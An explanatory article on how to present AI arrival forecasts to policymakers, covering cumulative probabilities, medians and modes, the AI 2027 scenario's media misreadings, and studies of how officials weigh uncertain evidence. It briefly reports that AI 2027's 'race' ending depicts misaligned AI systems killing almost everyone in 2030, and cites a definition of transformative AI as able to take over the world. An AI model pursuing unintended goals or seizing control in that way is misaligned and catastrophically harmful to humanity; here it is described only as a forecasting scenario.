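# How to tell policymakers when advanced AI may arrive without naming a single year

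## What an AI timeline forecast says

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone, such as matching top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Academics, company executives, think tanks and a few small specialist groups publish them. A full timeline gives the probability that the milestone will be reached by each date, with a higher probability by 2035, for example, than by the end of 2028. Most people hear only a single year, which leaves out information that governments need. Laws, treaties and new public bodies take years to set up, so the case for starting now depends on how likely the early dates are, and the case for slower projects depends on how likely the late ones are.

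### The milestones

Forecasts often use three broad terms. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI with roughly the range of abilities that people have. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US research organisation RAND, defines it as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains. *Transformative AI* is defined by its power and impact. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, uses the term in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* for AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with human ones, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. *Superintelligence* is AI well beyond the best humans. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the small forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines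 it as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over a typical professional on nearly every kind of mental work.

None of these has a precise boundary. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers planning a route from the valley can sensibly talk about when they will be inside it, and pack ropes for the poor visibility, but once the haze thickens they may disagree about whether they have entered it. Such disagreements have already begun. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test.

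### Why the answer is a spread of dates

The simplest reason is ignorance. Ord thinks there isn't enough evidence to pin the date down, and that lasting disagreement among well-informed people is a reason for each of them to give weight to a range of dates. Sarma and colleagues observe that people who have similar training, work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

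The AI Futures Project's model starts from a measured trend in the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete, counted in human working time. The forecasters extend that trend and guess what task length would amount to automating all of an AI company's coding. They then adjust for things a straight extrapolation misses, such as slower growth in computing power or AI speeding up AI research. Because nobody knows the right value for most of these quantities, they give each one a range. They draw a value from every range, run the model, and record the date it produces. Repeating this many times gives the model's distribution of dates.

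The forecasters say that only some of the model's values rest on data, that the rest are intuitive guesses, and that the model leaves things out. Each of them therefore adjusts the output by judgement to reach what they call an "all-things-considered" forecast. A probability in an AI timeline is a considered opinion expressed as a number, unlike a figure in an insurance table, which rests on thousands of past cases.

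### One forecast, read closely

Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project and is best known for *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario he published with Alexander and other colleagues. His January 2026 forecast, as Ord reports it, is a useful example, partly because it spans a very wide range of dates even though he is among those who expect advanced AI soon. It forecasts when AI will be "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks." His timeline has since shortened.

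The *cumulative probability* is the chance that the milestone has been reached by a given date. It can only rise as the date moves later. Ord divided Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential term, and adding up his figures gives a rough cumulative curve.

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Cumulative probability at its end | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 to January 2029 | 28% | 28% | about 9 points |
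| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 63% | about 9 points |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 76% | about 3 points |
| After January 2037 | 24% | – | under 1 point, up to 2050 |

The *median year* is the year by which the cumulative probability reaches 50%. Kokotajlo's was 2030, and AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the month as December. On this forecast, arrival by the end of 2030 was about as likely as arrival later.

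The *modal year* is the single most likely year, the peak of the curve. Newcomers most often go wrong in reading it. Kokotajlo's modal year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that the milestone would arrive by then. His cumulative probability passed 10% during 2027 and stood at 28% in January 2029, so he gave 2028 itself at most an 18% chance.

A *percentile* extends the idea of the median to other probabilities. The 10th percentile is the date by which the cumulative probability reaches 10%, and the 90th percentile is the date by which it reaches 90%. The span between them is the *80% interval*. The forecaster gives the true date a 10% chance of falling before this interval and a 10% chance of falling after it. Kokotajlo's 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

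The bottom row of the table is the *long right tail*, where substantial probability is spread thinly over distant dates. The dates after January 2037 together held 24% of the probability, close to the 28% for the term of the president then in office. A planner who dismissed the tail because each year in it is improbable would be ignoring nearly a quarter of the forecast.

Some of that tail may be probability that the milestone never arrives. The *chance of no arrival* is the probability that AI never reaches the milestone, or does not reach it within the period considered. Ord gives no separate figure for Kokotajlo, so the last tenth of the distribution includes both "in 2070" and "never". In a forecast dated 30 December 2025, Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance that there will still be no AGI in 2050. Forecasters can also ask about "never" directly. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, an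 early expert survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, let respondents tick a box marked "never" instead of choosing a year.

### Why the spread leans late

Ord compares Kokotajlo's curve with those of forecasters whose medians are much later and finds that they all have the same shape, stretched by different amounts. Each curve rises steeply, peaks, and then has a long decline to the right. There are good reasons for this shape.

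A milestone that has not yet arrived cannot arrive in the past, so a forecaster whose median is five years away has only five years on the early side and no limit on the late side. Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague, gave a very lopsided forecast in December 2025. His median for the full automation of an AI company's coding was mid-2032. His 10th percentile was mid-2027, five years earlier, and his 90th percentile was 2085, more than fifty years later.

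Growth assumptions also compound. If AI progress feeds on itself, a small change in how strongly it does so moves the date a long way, and moves it much further in the late direction. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, work through the mathematics of such a loop. In the simplest version, capability runs away to infinity after a time

T = 1 / (ε × g)

where g is the growth rate at the start and ε measures how strongly each improvement speeds up the next. Take g as 0.154 per month, which corresponds to doubling about every four and a half months, and ε as 0.39. T is then about 17 months. Make ε ten times smaller and T becomes ten times longer, nearly 14 years. At zero or below there is no runaway at all.

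In practice, nobody knows ε, and it could be just above zero, which would push T towards infinity. The chance of still waiting after a time t then shrinks only in proportion to 1/t, so looking twice as far ahead halves it. This makes the average waiting time infinite, even though any ε above zero makes the runaway certain to happen eventually. The average is therefore useless as a summary, but the median still works. Li and colleagues present this as mathematics and disclaim any forecast of real AI development, but the lesson about uncertain growth rates still applies. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project gave a related reason for the skew in its own model, which is that computing power and human research labour grow more slowly the further ahead one projects. Late arrivals therefore happen when growth is slow, which spreads the probability over more years.

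Forecasts also account for obstacles. The AI Futures Project lists chip production, investment, recruitment and energy as limits that could slow the growth of inputs, and Lifland lengthened his own forecast to allow for possible shortages of training data and undiscovered mistakes in the model. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (80,000 Hours, 2026), an interview recorded on 2 July, Ord says that recent leaps came mostly in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check an answer and the AI can practise at scale. An AI learning to run a café profitably has no such check. Ord adds that if greater scale has not produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, that may be a sign that the field needs new ideas. Nobody can schedule new ideas, so the absence of such AI by then would be evidence that the remaining wait will be longer.

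Kokotajlo doubts most such obstacles because the past decade of AI research overcame one supposed barrier after another. He singled out only two as especially plausible, learning continuously on the job and learning from little data. He still gave some probability to a much later arrival.

### The range of opinion in late 2026

Individual forecasts differ a good deal, partly because they use different milestones. The earliest dates mostly come from people who run or founded AI companies. In the second half of 2026, Demis Hassabis, founder of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). He uses "AGI" to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. He gave no probability, so a listener cannot tell whether he thinks AGI by then is slightly more likely than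 not or nearly certain.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50% in an interview, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Legg describes minimal AGI as AI that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI, which could also do things like devise new scientific theories, would follow three to six years later. If minimal AGI arrived in 2028, full AGI would arrive between 2031 and 2034.

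The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows these forecasts closely, thinks November's general shift towards earlier dates was in the right direction. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, published on 18 November, Mowshowitz (2026) still puts the chance of AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at a little under 50%. He also insists that a plan is bad if it fails when the crucial events come later than 2027.

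Ord expects advanced AI later than the others in this group. In the July interview, his median for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% interval from about three years to more than a hundred years away. He could not rule out arrival within nine months. His milestone is more demanding than Legg's minimal AGI, so the decade between their dates overstates their disagreement. His forecast also predates the evidence that led other forecasters to revise theirs in November.

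### Who in government hears the numbers

Sarma and colleagues address their advice on using forecasts mainly to US executive agencies, Congress and the national security community. The equivalents in other countries are ministers and their advisers, parliamentary committees, defence and intelligence planners, and the officials who draft technology policy.

Legislators hear timeline forecasts in committee hearings, where a witness may have a minute to answer. Ministers read them in briefings, which officials often assemble from think-tank reports like RAND's (language models drafted most of that report, and its human researchers directed and checked the work). Both groups also see forecasts in the press. In early 2026 the Guardian, the Independent and the Daily Mirror ran stories on the AI Futures Project's revised dates, and the project complained that the stories contained substantial errors.

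Company leaders supply many of the most quotable dates. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". Executives like him are worth listening to because they see systems that outsiders do not, but they also raise money on the strength of what they expect to build. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and they advise officials to use forecasts to work out which scenarios to prepare for, rather than as "point estimates to optimize around".

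## Why a named year is heard as a narrow forecast

*AI 2027* is a well-documented case of a forecast being reduced to one year in public discussion. Kokotajlo and four co-authors published it on 3 April 2025 as a story in dated instalments. In the story, AI systems get better at coding through 2025 and 2026, then take over AI research in 2027. By December of that year, they far exceed the best humans at every cognitive task. Partway through 2027, the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the leading American company continues development, and in 2030 AI systems with goals their makers did not intend kill almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company successfully switches to a safer way of building AI.

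Rodriguez reports in *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* that over a million people read the AI 2027 scenario in its first few weeks, including the US vice-president, JD Vance. Ord, writing for Forethought, notes that many media outlets reported it as a sharp prediction, though it was meant as an important illustration.

### How 2027 got into the title

Lifland explained the history of the date in episode 50 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026). He wrote the first draft in early 2024, when Kokotajlo's median year for AGI was 2027. By February 2025, two months before publication, Kokotajlo had moved his median to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. Shifting the story by even a year would have required extensive rewriting, so the authors kept the date.

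The year in the title started as the lead author's median forecast. By publication it was the team's modal year, meaning the single most likely one, and they expected it to pass without AGI. Mowshowitz later wrote in *AI 144 Thanks for the Models* that the team gave roughly a 30% chance of powerful AI by 2027 when it published, and that Kokotajlo gave about 40%.

A visitor to the website in April 2025 would have had trouble working this out. On the front page, Kokotajlo and colleagues introduced the scenario as "our best guess" about the impact of superhuman AI. They added in a footnote, which *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* reproduces, that the scenario "depicts something like our mode" and that their median was "somewhat longer", but they gave no figure. Anyone who followed the footnote to the detailed forecast found medians for Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, who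 wrote that part, but apparently none for Kokotajlo.

Scott Alexander, the co-author who rewrote the drafts of *AI 2027* to make them more engaging, hedged a little when the scenario came out. He subtitled his Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027* "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The subtitle was candid, but readers needed a range and it only gave them a second year.

### The argument of November 2025

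In November 2025 Kokotajlo posted on X that events were running somewhat slower than the scenario. He said the authors' timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and were now a bit longer still. His usual answer had become "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though".

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience at New York University and a long-standing critic of the scenario, treated the post as a climbdown. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus also reported that Sriram Krishnan, then a senior White House policy adviser, was angry that he had been "sold a bill of goods". That is Marcus's phrase and may be harsher than anything Krishnan wrote. Reuters' *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026) describes Krishnan as a leading figure in shaping US policy on frontier technologies.

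Other critics wanted the authors to change the title or retract the scenario. On 22 November the authors added a note to the foreword, writing that they did not know exactly when AGI would be built, that 2027 had been their "modal (most likely) year" at publication, and that their medians had been somewhat longer. They gave no figures for the medians, but linked the words "somewhat longer" to an explanation of right-skewed histograms, in which the median falls later than the mode.

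### Three errors in the newspapers

The note did not prevent further confusion in newspaper stories in January 2026, after the AI Futures Project released its new forecasting model. The project replied with a list of three errors and the outlets that had made each one.

The first was to imply that the authors had been confident about 2027. The project named the Guardian, the business magazine Inc and the Daily Mirror as having done this. Inc's story, *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), is the clearest example. It opens with the claim that Kokotajlo had predicted the world would end in April 2027. In the scenario, humanity dies in 2030, and only in one of the two endings. The authors were also unsure about that ending. Lifland recalls that many of them put the chance of a misaligned AI killing everyone at close to 50%, and his own figure is now lower.

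The second error was to compare an old mode with a new median, or something resembling a median. The project said the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had made this error. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, which has almost the same headline as the Guardian's story, illustrates the comparison. It reported that the forecast for fully autonomous coding had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s, and that 2034 was the new horizon for superintelligence. The figures below show that comparison alongside ones that use the same statistic on both dates.

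| What is compared | April 2025 | January 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's modal year for AGI | 2027 | 2028 | about 1 year |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2½ years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | about 3½ years |
| Superintelligence, scenario date against press date | 2027 | 2034 | about 7 years |

Both men really had moved their dates back, but the mixed comparison made the change look two to seven times as large. That mattered because the Irish Examiner treated the size of the delay as evidence about AI itself. Its story presented the revision as part of a wider loss of confidence that AGI was imminent, with experts explaining why others were also pushing their dates back.

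Some of the new figures on the website were dates produced by setting every uncertain quantity in the model to its median, not medians of the full set of simulations. The project warns that the two can differ significantly. Suppose, for example, that a milestone needs two steps, one after the other, and that each step independently has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median for each step is one year, so a run on median settings gives a total of two years. But both steps are quick only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), and otherwise the total is at least eleven years, so the median total is eleven years.

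On the podcast, for example, Lifland gave a median of about 2032 for the full automation of coding and 2035 for AGI. A journalist who subtracted one date from the other would get a gap of about three years, but Lifland's median for the gap itself was only about a year and a quarter.

The third error was to attribute one author's settings to another. The default date on the model's website came from Lifland's settings and was labelled as such at the top left, but the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror presented it as Kokotajlo's view. The two men's medians for AGI were about four years apart at the time. For automated coding, Kokotajlo's median was 2029 and Lifland's was 2032, so the "early 2030s" in the newspapers matched only Lifland's.

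Even Lifland did not fully agree with the forecast on the website. He thought the model put automated coding about a year and a half too early and AGI about a year and a half too late, and he had adjusted his own forecast accordingly. The newspapers had reported the model's unadjusted output, based on Lifland's settings, as another man's prediction.

Hostility or haste might explain some of these misreadings, but not the one by Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo at length in September 2025. Her sympathetic and mostly careful summary of the conversation says his median for superintelligence was 2027 when AI 2027 was published. His median even for AGI, the earlier milestone, was 2028. The title gave 2027 and no other figure, so it was natural to guess that 2027 was his central estimate.

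### The authors' share of the blame

The AI Futures Project wrote that comparing the old mode with the new median was wrong. But it accepted part of the blame, calling the matter "tricky" because it had not reported the old medians or the new mode very prominently. Lifland agrees that the name helped fix attention on the date more than the team had anticipated. He still thinks many readers moved in the right direction by taking an early arrival more seriously.

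Mowshowitz defends the title. He argues that a group that sees a large chance of events unfolding in 2027 should make people aware of it, and he vouches from personal dealings that the authors reported what they believed. He calls the demand for a retraction absurd because a scenario is a hypothetical, and he thinks changing its dates after every new estimate would mislead people more. He does concede to the critics that the authors should display their current median prominently, with the actual number in a larger footnote.

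He is right about the retraction, but the defence covers only the decision to write about 2027, not the decision to leave out the medians. "Our most likely year is 2027, but Kokotajlo's median is 2028 and Lifland's is 2031" would have fitted under the title and given journalists the correct starting point for any later comparison. Lifland says the authors worried about looking overconfident when they decided to write two endings. But the story forks only after AI has begun to speed up its own development, so the endings show different outcomes but share the same early date, which conveys almost no uncertainty about timing.

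The authors deserve a good share of the blame for the second error. They deserve less for the third, since the label was there to read, although they could have foreseen that visitors would take the default for the most famous author's view. They have since changed the default to Kokotajlo's settings. The newspapers are mostly to blame for the first error, because nothing the authors published supports the claim that they expected the world to end in April 2027.

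Better disclosure would probably not have prevented all of this misreading. The Irish Examiner's headline announced a delay, and its story opened by saying that Kokotajlo had "rolled back" his timeline, even though the journalist had the correct information and included it further down. The story reported that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess, that some of the authors had longer timelines, and that Kokotajlo said his team's timelines had been longer than 2027 from the start.

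### What listeners do with a single year

In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast was about four years away. Ord thinks almost everyone who heard "4 years" would understand something like "between 3 and 5 years". This is plausible, and the coverage of *AI 2027* fits it. Ord discusses forecasts with policymakers, but he reports no experiment, so "almost everyone" is his impression.

If he is right, the listener misses most of the forecast. Kokotajlo's January 2026 forecast gave AGI only about a 22% chance of arriving in three to five years. By that forecast, a minister who heard "4 years" in this way and planned for that window would have a more than 75% chance of planning for the wrong period. There was a 28% chance that AGI would arrive earlier and about a 50% chance that it would arrive later.

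People probably hear a named year as a narrow forecast because most years they hear about in public life come from a schedule. When a government announces that an election will take place in 2028 or that a railway will open in 2031, listeners can safely assume a margin of a year or so, perhaps more for the railway. A bare year for AGI sounds the same, so they assume a similar margin, although the actual margin runs from one year to more than twenty-five.

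Ord says academics may hope that others will hear a named year as a median, but in his experience most people hear it as the moment when they may start complaining that the event hasn't happened. The wording of news coverage supports this. TechCentral.ie ran the headline *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026), Marcus wrote of a postponement, and the Irish Examiner wrote of a delay. These words suggest a missed commitment, but a forecaster whose median moves from 2028 to 2030 before either date arrives hasn't missed anything.

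The form of *AI 2027* strengthened the impression of certainty. Its authors thought claims about the future were often frustratingly vague, so they made theirs as concrete as they could, accepting that this meant depicting "one of many possible futures". Lifland says that a scenario feels more pressing and real to readers than an abstract argument does. It is also less likely to come true, since every added detail could turn out otherwise. For example, *AI 2027* gives its fictional AI a specific set of goals, and Lifland recalls giving that choice a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. If the probability is 15%, the early date has a 30% chance, and the two are independent, the chance that both come true is under 5%, before counting anything else in the plot.

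Choosing the "most likely" outcome also causes trouble inside the story. Lifland considers an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month. An author who writes down the likeliest outcome for each month will always leave the event out, yet the chance of at least one such event in the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027 is 1 − 0.97³³, or about 63%. The resulting story is therefore unlikely as a whole, even though each month in it is likely. The date in the title had the same weakness, because a modal year can be the likeliest single year and still be unlikely to be right.

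In his original criticism, Marcus wrote that there was probably some very small chance of events going exactly as the scenario describes, and a vastly higher chance that they would not. Anyone who has written a detailed scenario, including this one, could agree with that. But an official would need to know how likely AGI is by 2027, or by 2030, and the criticism leaves that open. Marcus separately objects to the scenario's reasoning about the speed of AI progress, which he finds thin.

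Single years can also make people appear to disagree when they don't. Ord notes that both AI enthusiasts and people worried about catastrophe stress that the world could be transformed within a few years. More conservative people reply that ten to twenty years is likelier. Both statements are true on Ord's own distribution, because the first group is describing an early possibility that would matter enormously while the second is describing where more of the probability lies. If each side gives only a single year, an official hears two experts contradicting each other and may conclude that one must be wrong.

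Reading a named year as a narrow forecast can cause complacency as easily as alarm. After Kokotajlo changed his answer to "around 2030", Marcus wrote that the two of them now agreed that AGI probably wouldn't come this decade. That was a fair reading of a median around the decade's end. But Marcus also declared that AGI "is NOT in fact coming in Trump's second term, and never was", which Kokotajlo's revision did not support. Two months later, Kokotajlo still gave a 28% chance of AGI before that term ended in January 2029. A reader who had first taken "2027" as a promise could now take "2030" as a guarantee that AGI would not come sooner. By April, Kokotajlo was moving his dates earlier again (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

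## What policy audiences take from a forecast

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that showed legislators or officials a range of possible dates for advanced AI and asked what they took from it. The closest evidence on officials concerns other subjects, such as aid programmes, global warming and military operations. One experiment did test AI dates, but its participants were members of the American public, and each read at most a single year. Anyone preparing an AI briefing therefore has to extrapolate from these results, some of which apply better than others.

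### Aid officials and margins of error

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested 400 people recruited through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, mostly programme officers in government agencies and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were aid agency staff and researchers. Few of the policymakers could set policy alone, but their superiors, Vivalt and Coville point out, often have no time to read research and rely on briefings from staff like these. AI forecasts reach ministers in much the same way.

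Participants first assigned probabilities to the possible effects of an aid programme, such as how much cash payments to families would raise school enrolment. They then saw the results of two hypothetical studies and assigned probabilities again. The researchers randomly varied whether the results tended to be above or below what the participant had expected, and whether the margins of error were narrow, wide or missing.

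They compared the answers with a standard rule for combining an old belief with new evidence. For bell-shaped uncertainty, the rule is

new estimate = old estimate + k × (evidence − old estimate)

k = (old uncertainty)² / [(old uncertainty)² + (uncertainty of the evidence)²]

where each uncertainty is a standard deviation. The weight k runs from 0, which means ignoring the evidence, to 1, which means adopting it outright. Suppose an official expects AGI in 20 years with a standard deviation of 5, then hears a forecast of 4 years. If the forecast's standard deviation is also 5, k is one half and the official should move to 12 years. If it is 15, k is only one tenth and the official should move to about 18. Real timelines are lopsided, so this is only a sketch. But it does show what is missing from a bare "4 years". The official has to guess the margin, and the right response depends heavily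 on the guess.

Vivalt and Coville looked for two departures from the rule. One was a tendency to accept good news, meaning results better than the participant had expected, more readily. Good news roughly doubled the odds that a participant gave the new results more than half the weight. In one analysis it raised k by 0.17, a large change on a scale from 0 to 1. In a narrower analysis the increase was 0.08 and could have been due to chance. The data were noisy, with only 55% of the answers implying a weight between 0 and 1.

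The other departure was variance neglect, or paying too little attention to how uncertain the evidence is. When the margins of error widened, participants reduced the weight they gave the results by less than the rule required. This finding is the closer of the two to the misreading of AI timelines, but it is also the weaker, because it reached statistical significance in one of three analyses.

Vivalt and Coville also simulated how both habits would affect someone who read six studies of the same programme. That person's 95% range would be 2.2 percentage points wide, when correct reasoning would give 3.2, and they would expect an effect about 9% too large. These figures are based on noisy estimates, and the researchers are reluctant to rely on them too heavily.

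Another part of the session suggests that people do notice uncertainty when they have a decision to make. Participants divided a small sum of real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one randomly chosen person's decision. Those who had seen wide margins of error gave 8.4 percentage points less to cash transfers than those who had seen narrow ones, and 5.7 points more to research. An official who is indifferent to an 80% interval when there is nothing to decide might still use it when choosing between two programmes.

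Participants also responded more appropriately to precision when they saw the number of people studied than when they saw the equivalent margin of error. An AI timeline has no sample size, so forecasters can't present its precision this way.

Policymakers may disagree about what counts as good news in an AI timeline. An official responsible for safety rules might welcome a late date because it leaves more time, while an industry minister hoping for growth might welcome an early one. If the aid result carries over, each will more readily accept the forecast they like, and a single briefing could increase disagreement between their departments. This is a guess, because the aid result comes from a setting in which everybody agreed that higher enrolment was better.

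The policymakers also started out more certain than the researchers, despite reporting less familiarity with the programmes. This may matter more than either bias. Under the rule above, k is small when the old uncertainty is small, so even a perfectly logical person who starts out too certain will barely change their estimate.

### Climate negotiators and thirty models

Climate forecasts resemble AI timelines more closely than aid studies do, because they concern a distant outcome, their models disagree, and the answer depends partly on what governments do in the meantime. For *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues interviewed 217 policymakers at COP21, the 2015 United Nations climate conference in Paris. The sample was unusually senior for this kind of research. About half were negotiators, and eight led their country's delegation.

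The interviewers asked each person how likely it was that warming in 2100, compared with pre-industrial temperatures, would be less than 2°C, 2–3°C, 3–4°C, or more than 4°C. They then showed the projections of 30 climate models for one emissions path and asked for the four probabilities again, assuming that path.

About 19% of the policymakers adopted the models' forecast almost exactly, 61% moved towards it, and 18% did not change any of their four numbers. Most of those who moved did so only a short way. Bosetti and colleagues measured the distance between sets of probabilities on a scale from 0 (identical) to about 1.4 (completely different). On average, the policymakers' second answers were 0.21 from their first answers and 0.32 from the models' forecast.

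The researchers treat the models' forecast as the rational answer for anyone without special knowledge. That standard is reasonable for climate, where the 30 models came from the main international scientific assessment, but it would be too strict for AI. An official who sees Kokotajlo's January 2026 forecast, and knows that Ord's median is about eight years later for a somewhat different milestone, has good reason to move their own estimate only part of the way towards either. A briefer should expect officials to do this whether or not it is justified.

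Bosetti and colleagues also tested three ways of drawing the projections. One third of the policymakers saw a box covering the middle 90% of the models' estimates, with a line for the average. Another third saw the same box with a dot for each model outside it. The rest saw the box with a dot for every model.

Showing policymakers every model made them more likely, apparently by about 16 percentage points, to shift a given probability towards the forecast. The advantage was not statistically significant when the researchers instead measured how far policymakers' estimates were from the forecast overall. There was no advantage for warming above 4°C, the extreme end of the range. This is discouraging for AI timeline forecasts, which have long right tails.

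Only 18% of the policymakers in the experiment gave four probabilities that added up to 100%, so the researchers had to rescale everyone else's. If a briefer asks an official offhand for the odds that advanced AI will arrive in each of several periods, the official's answers probably won't add up to 100% either.

The researchers also asked people to take the emissions path as given, but could not rule out that some let their own doubts about it affect their answers. Many AI timelines assume that governments do not deliberately slow development. An official who thinks a slowdown is likely could easily and similarly read the forecast as giving a later date than it does, without noticing that the forecaster had set slowdowns aside.

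Negotiators stayed further from the models' forecast than the other policymakers did. Bosetti and colleagues suggest that they may have been reluctant, consciously or not, to depart from their country's negotiating position. The study can't confirm this, though it is plausible. A minister who has announced that AGI is imminent, or decades away, may be similarly reluctant to accept a forecast that contradicts that position.

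The climate and aid results conflict on how much weight people give new evidence. The negotiators gave it too little by the researchers' standard, while the typical participant in the aid experiment gave it too much considering its margins of error. The stakes could explain the difference, since a hypothetical study of school meals threatens nobody's position. If so, an official new to AI timelines may overreact to a single forecast, while one who has already spoken publicly about them may hardly react at all.

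### Percentages in place of words

Many people who advise governments dislike putting numbers on judgements. They worry that a percentage makes a guess look scientific and so encourages rash decisions. AI timelines are clearly open to this objection because their probabilities are opinions, however carefully formed.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested the objection with 407 national security officials at two US military colleges. Most were American officers at or near the rank of colonel, and about a quarter were civilians. They read fictional proposals for a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces fighting insurgents. A random half saw the chances in words, such as "likely", while the rest saw percentages, such as 65%. Everybody then rated their support for the action and for waiting for more information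 on seven-point scales.

| Who rated the proposals | Proposals | Change in support when percentages replaced words | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 208 officials, National War College | All three | −0.10 | No |
| The same 208 officials | Hostage rescue with middling odds | −0.92 | Yes |
| 199 officials, Air University | Hostage rescue with middling odds | −0.81 | Yes |
| 1,458 members of the public, online | All three | −0.45 | Yes |

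Support for action did not rise overall in any of the three groups, though it should have if percentages created false confidence. It fell in two groups and hardly changed in the third, the larger group of officials. That group's support for the hostage rescue did drop, which could have been chance because it was the only significant result among nine combinations of proposal and odds. But the Air University officials rated the same proposal, and their support for it also dropped, while their support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11.

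These results show no sign that percentages make officials reckless, and some sign that they make officials more careful. That is good evidence against leaving the numbers out of an AI briefing. It is much weaker evidence about a full timeline, because these officials read a few separate probabilities about one operation rather than a curve across twenty-five years.

Extra caution may also be less useful with AI than with a hostage rescue. Hesitating before sending soldiers into danger looks prudent, but a government that waits for a better AI forecast loses years it could have used to prepare. A minister who hears "28% by January 2029" might respond by commissioning another report. Friedman and colleagues accept that acting on incomplete information is sometimes right. A briefer would do well to state the downside of waiting when giving the odds.

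The same researchers found a drawback to asking people for numbers. They had the National War College officials and 1,561 members of the public judge how likely various statements about foreign policy were to be true. People who answered in percentages were more overconfident than people who chose from seven phrases, and using percentages harmed the least accurate people most. A briefing writer who has only a vague sense that AGI is "very likely" by 2040 may write down 95% and so express more certainty than they had.

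Overconfidence is widespread among national security officials. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed 63,130 judgements by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 58% of the time. If they had made every judgement with less certainty, 96% of them would have scored better.

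These were quick survey answers, and official assessments get more checking, but Friedman argues that intuition still shapes decisions. Friedman also found the same bias for facts and forecasts, and for words and numbers. The result lends some support to Ord's impression that a listener turns "4 years" into "between 3 and 5 years". People who are too sure of their own judgements may well assume too narrow a range when a forecaster gives none. But Friedman measured the confidence officials expressed, and did not ask them to interpret someone else's forecast.

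The officials were particularly prone to judging that something was true when it wasn't. Friedman concludes that intelligence agencies should avoid forecasts built around a single outcome and always have analysts consider several hypotheses. He also found that two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence. Training that short could fit into a ministerial briefing, although teaching people to make better judgements may not teach them to read a timeline.

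### The public and three arrival years

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested how people respond to different AI arrival dates by surveying 2,440 US adults in March 2024. Their paper appeared in *The Journal of Politics*, and UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reproduces the abstract. Three groups read that experts expected AI to become able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. The forecast year was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. A fourth group saw no timeline.

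Menon and Zhang's results suggest that an early date does not create more urgency than a later one. Shorter timelines, including 2026, generally did not increase concern about job loss. They also did not raise support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or funding for retraining. When the researchers pooled the three groups, reading about AI's arrival did raise concern about unemployment, but it did not change policy preferences.

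UC Merced's press release, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), is muddled on this point. According to one passage, shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious. According to a later one, only the 2060 group became significantly more worried about job loss, possibly because the distant date seemed more believable, though that explanation is untested. The study's abstract is the better guide to the main result, which is that moving the date closer did not generally increase concern.

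The "no effect" result makes a big effect of the date on these attitudes unlikely, at least after one short text, but a small effect could have been missed. If the four groups were equal, each had 610 people. A comparison of two groups that size would usually detect a difference of about one sixth of a standard deviation, which most researchers would call small.

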